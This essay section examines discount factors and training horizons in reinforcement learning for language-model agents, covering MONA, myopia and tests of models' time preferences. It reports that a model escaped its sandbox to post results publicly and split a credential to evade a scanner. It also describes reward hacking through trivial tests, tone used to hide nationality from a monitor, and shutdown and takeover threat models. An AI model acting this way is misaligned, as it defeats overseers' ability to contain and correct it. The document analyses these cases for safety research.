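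Thornley's argument is a partial answer to this charge. Outside such grids, a competent agent can't fully control how long it runs, because every length has some chance of occurring whatever it does. It will therefore not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. But it also won't try to keep running when people would want it to. If a flat battery counted as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot would not make a detour to recharge. Making an agent impatient has a different drawback, because it affects every task whose rewards come late. A robot with γ = 0.9 might well stop to recharge if the charger were close, but it would not spend 7 steps getting a tool that doubled its output from then on.

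## What horizons are language-model agents trained on, and do they discount?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and adding that token gives the next state. An episode ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer, or when the text reaches a maximum length. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

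Most designers do not discount this reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and found that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. Every episode ends, so the total reward is finite without discounting. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives another reason, that discounting would penalise long answers relative to short ones. At γ = 0.99 per token, the reward for a correct answer after 1,000 tokens would shrink to 0.00004 of its undiscounted value.

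Many of these methods use a second number below 1, λ (lambda), which is easy to mistake for a discount factor. PPO estimates how much each token contributed to the final reward by adding up later changes in the estimated value of the text, giving a change k tokens later the weight λᵏ. *TPPO* (2026), a variant of PPO that also sets γ to 1, explains that a smaller λ weakens the signal from a distant final reward. This would reduce noise without changing which answers training favours if the value estimates were exact. But when they are poor, early tokens may get too little credit for a much later result, so a model could end up short-sighted even at γ = 1.

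With γ at 1 and a single reward at the end, a model gains nothing from running longer unless its answer improves, whereas the agents in the last section earned reward at every step. But the model still loses its reward if people stop it before it answers. It also gives up no reward by disabling an off-button, as long as it still finishes in time, while those agents gave up reward for every step they spent doing so. Whether training teaches a model to disable off-buttons presumably depends on whether its tasks ever give it the chance.

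### Rewards for finishing sooner

Some designers do discount, usually to save computing time. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the correct ones. If γ is close enough to 1, the expected reward is roughly

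p × [1 - (1-γ)(L-1)].

Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy reaches the highest accuracy available to the model and, among the policies that do, gives the shortest correct answers on average.

The γ needed to favour a longer, more accurate answer depends on the problem. Suppose a model can answer in 200 tokens with 80 per cent accuracy, or in 1,000 tokens with 90 per cent accuracy. The longer answer has the higher expected discounted reward only if γ is above 0.99985. At γ = 0.999, the shorter answer's expected discounted reward is 0.65 and the longer one's is 0.33.

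The table gives some of their results on mathematics tests.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

They chose each γ to give the shortest answers without reducing accuracy in training, so the table shows the effect of a carefully chosen discount. In a separate test on a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened the answers further but could make them less accurate. When the discount covered the whole response instead of only the reasoning, models occasionally dropped zeros from long numbers.

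Discounting has a similar effect on tasks with several turns. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With a lower γ, the model needed fewer guesses, approaching the figure of about 5.6 that the paper gives for the best strategy, which is to halve the range each time. *IterResearch* (2025) trained a research agent with γ = 0.995 per step, which made its average run 5.7 per cent shorter.

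Many methods for training agents cannot discount in this way because they treat a whole interaction as one action with one reward, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, fixes γ at 1. People who use these methods adjust the maximum number of turns instead. Yang and colleagues describe other ways to keep answers short. ThinkPrune, for example, gives no reward to answers above a length limit and lowers the limit as training goes on. DAPO penalizes answers above a length threshold, and the penalty grows with the excess.

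### How far ahead the reward reaches

With γ at 1, the end of the episode sets the horizon, as the final year did for the halibut planner. If a coding agent's episode ends when its program passes a set of tests, a fault that appears a month later doesn't lower its reward. A grader can extend the horizon by lowering the reward for such faults, but only for those it can predict.

Episodes vary widely in length. Ayoub and colleagues capped most answers at between 786 and 4,096 tokens, while some tasks in *GEM* run to more than 100 turns. Companies say less about their largest training runs. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that developers might train over "a week or a month at most", not a year. Introducing the episode, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the current limit at a week.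 Shah was speaking personally, and his remark sounds more like a rough forecast than a measurement.

A software agent that takes one step every ten seconds takes about 60,000 steps in a week. If it does not discount, it gives a reward at the last step as much weight as one at the first. At γ = 0.999, a reward even 10,000 steps away would have a weight of only 0.00005.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for long-running tasks, which can act on its own over "hours, days, or even weeks". This is how long the trained model can run; OpenAI does not give the length of its training episodes. During limited use inside the company, the model was more persistent than its predecessors. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox,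 the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running.

We would expect such persistence from an agent that loses no reward by taking longer. With ten-second steps and γ = 0.99, an hour's delay would cut a reward to less than 3 per cent of its value. But OpenAI does not say what γ it used, and the persistence may have other causes. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Some of the misconduct may therefore have come from forgetting a rule, although the model that disguised the credential wrote that it was getting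 around the scanner.

### Asking models to choose between sums of money

Since γ does not show how patient a trained model is, researchers have borrowed a method from behavioural economics and asked models to choose between money now and more money later. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum after a delay. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that a model treated as equivalent to $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, the model gives money at that delay half the weight of money now. Plotting the weight against the delay gives a discount curve.

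A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve, which assumes a constant discount rate, fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve. They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

The shape of the curve alone does not support that conclusion. Suppose the weight after t months is 1/(1+kt), which is hyperbolic for any positive k. Money five years away keeps 62 per cent of its weight if k is 0.01, but less than 2 per cent if k is 1. A model that imitates many people could also produce such a curve without discounting anything itself, because people who each discount at a different constant rate produce a declining rate when averaged, as the panel of experts did earlier.

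Answers to questions about money also reflect things other than impatience, such as the interest that earlier money can earn. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), one model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller sum in one week. It took the smaller sum when it was 17 cents but waited when it was 16. Taken literally, these choices imply a discount rate between 280 and 390 per cent a year, at which $1,000 a year from now is worth at most $60. When asked to explain the switch, the model cited a "common pattern in intertemporal choice" and hyperbolic discounting. It may just have been repeating what psychologists have written about people.

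Other models do not give orderly answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting, using sums of about $25, $55 and $85. A consistent discounter should be more willing to wait when the extra payment is larger and less willing when the delay is longer. Most of the models, including several trained to reason before they answer, did not show this pattern, so a discount rate fitted to their answers would mean very little.

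*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the same kind of forced choice, partly because it separates preference from effort and planning. That makes the measurement cleaner but less informative about long tasks, which consist mostly of effort and planning. It is not known whether a model that prefers $1,000 now would also cut corners on a week's work. Mazeika and colleagues report signs that models act on their stated preferences in open-ended settings, but they do not report this for preferences about time. A direct test would be to give the same model the money questions and a task that it could either finish quickly or do better by first building a tool.

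### Short-sighted by design

The agent in the last section had γ = 0 and relied on people's ratings for its foresight. Researchers call such agents myopic and have discussed them for years. They hoped a myopic agent would not deceive people, since deception often means giving up reward now to get more later.

*Open Problems with Myopia* explains how this could fail. Suppose pressing a button gives an agent 1 unit in the current episode but takes away 10 units in the next. A myopic agent should press, but it might reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it ends up with -9 units. If neither presses, it gets 0, so it would refrain, just as a far-sighted agent would. One commenter replies that current training methods discourage this kind of reasoning, given suitable training tasks. The post also raises a more practical worry,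 that training an agent on immediate rewards may not produce one that thinks only about immediate rewards.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned myopia into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

r + A,

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps do not count. The purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through a series of steps that its designers would not want and that pay off only in combination. Under MONA, a step that sets up a later trick earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks the step itself is useful.

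In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that it had not seen. With MONA, its score was lower but its programs were better, although both methods used the same rewards.

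In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and critically for an English one. The MONA agent did not, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

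The third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent on a small grid with two boxes earned 1 unit for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both and earn 2 units. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step ahead did the task as intended, and one with a longer horizon learned to block the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did so without blocking the camera.

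MONA works only if the overseer judges each step before seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the later decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. MONA also does not stop an agent from cheating within a single step, for example by writing code that looks up the expected answers, or from misleading the overseer about its current step.

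The main drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a mistake, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do little harm and ordinary monitoring could catch most cheating. That reason looks weaker after OpenAI's experience with the disguised credential, which resembles the tricks MONA is meant to prevent.

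An overseer can still achieve more with a myopic agent than alone. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but does not know how. An AI that cares only about approval for its next suggestion could get them to that goal if they can recognise a good next step. Carlsmith admits that some important tasks may be too hard to check this way, and that developers who train AI directly on long-term results may outcompete those who don't.

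### Do short episodes produce short-sighted goals?

If training accidentally teaches a model to deceive, Shah expects it to learn to seek a high score within a week, or however long its training episodes last. Wanting to take over the world would require a much longer-term goal. Shah's expectation is reasonable because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour only if reward follows in the same episode. A model that sacrifices some of this week's score for gains next year will, on average, learn to stop doing so.

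However, this pressure operates only when having a long-term goal lowers the model's score on its current tasks. A model with such a goal might do every task as well as one that aims only for a high score, perhaps because good results keep it in use, and rewards based on results could not then distinguish the two.

Short episodes can also teach concern for the distant future. Carlsmith points out that when a company trains a model not to help build a bomb, it wants the model to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. Businesses will also want AI that pursues goals such as next year's profits. Carlsmith argues that training for long-term goals, in long or short episodes, makes a model's goals more likely to extend beyond the episode.

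Shah knows of no argument that rules out deception learned on short tasks carrying over to long ones, but does not expect it by default. The one-legged robot kept hopping for far longer than its training episodes lasted, but that is weak evidence about goals.

The length of training episodes probably limits what a model can learn by trial and error more than it limits the model's goals. A model trained on week-long episodes cannot learn by trial and error that a particular plan yields results after a year. But its training texts may describe such plans, and it may have picked up long-term goals from the same texts or from raters who care about the future. Shah's argument is therefore most convincing for goals that a model acquires through being trained to get high scores.

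Even a model whose objective covers only the coming week could do a lot of damage, by the turning-point argument in the last section. OpenAI's model found a way out of its sandbox in only an hour.
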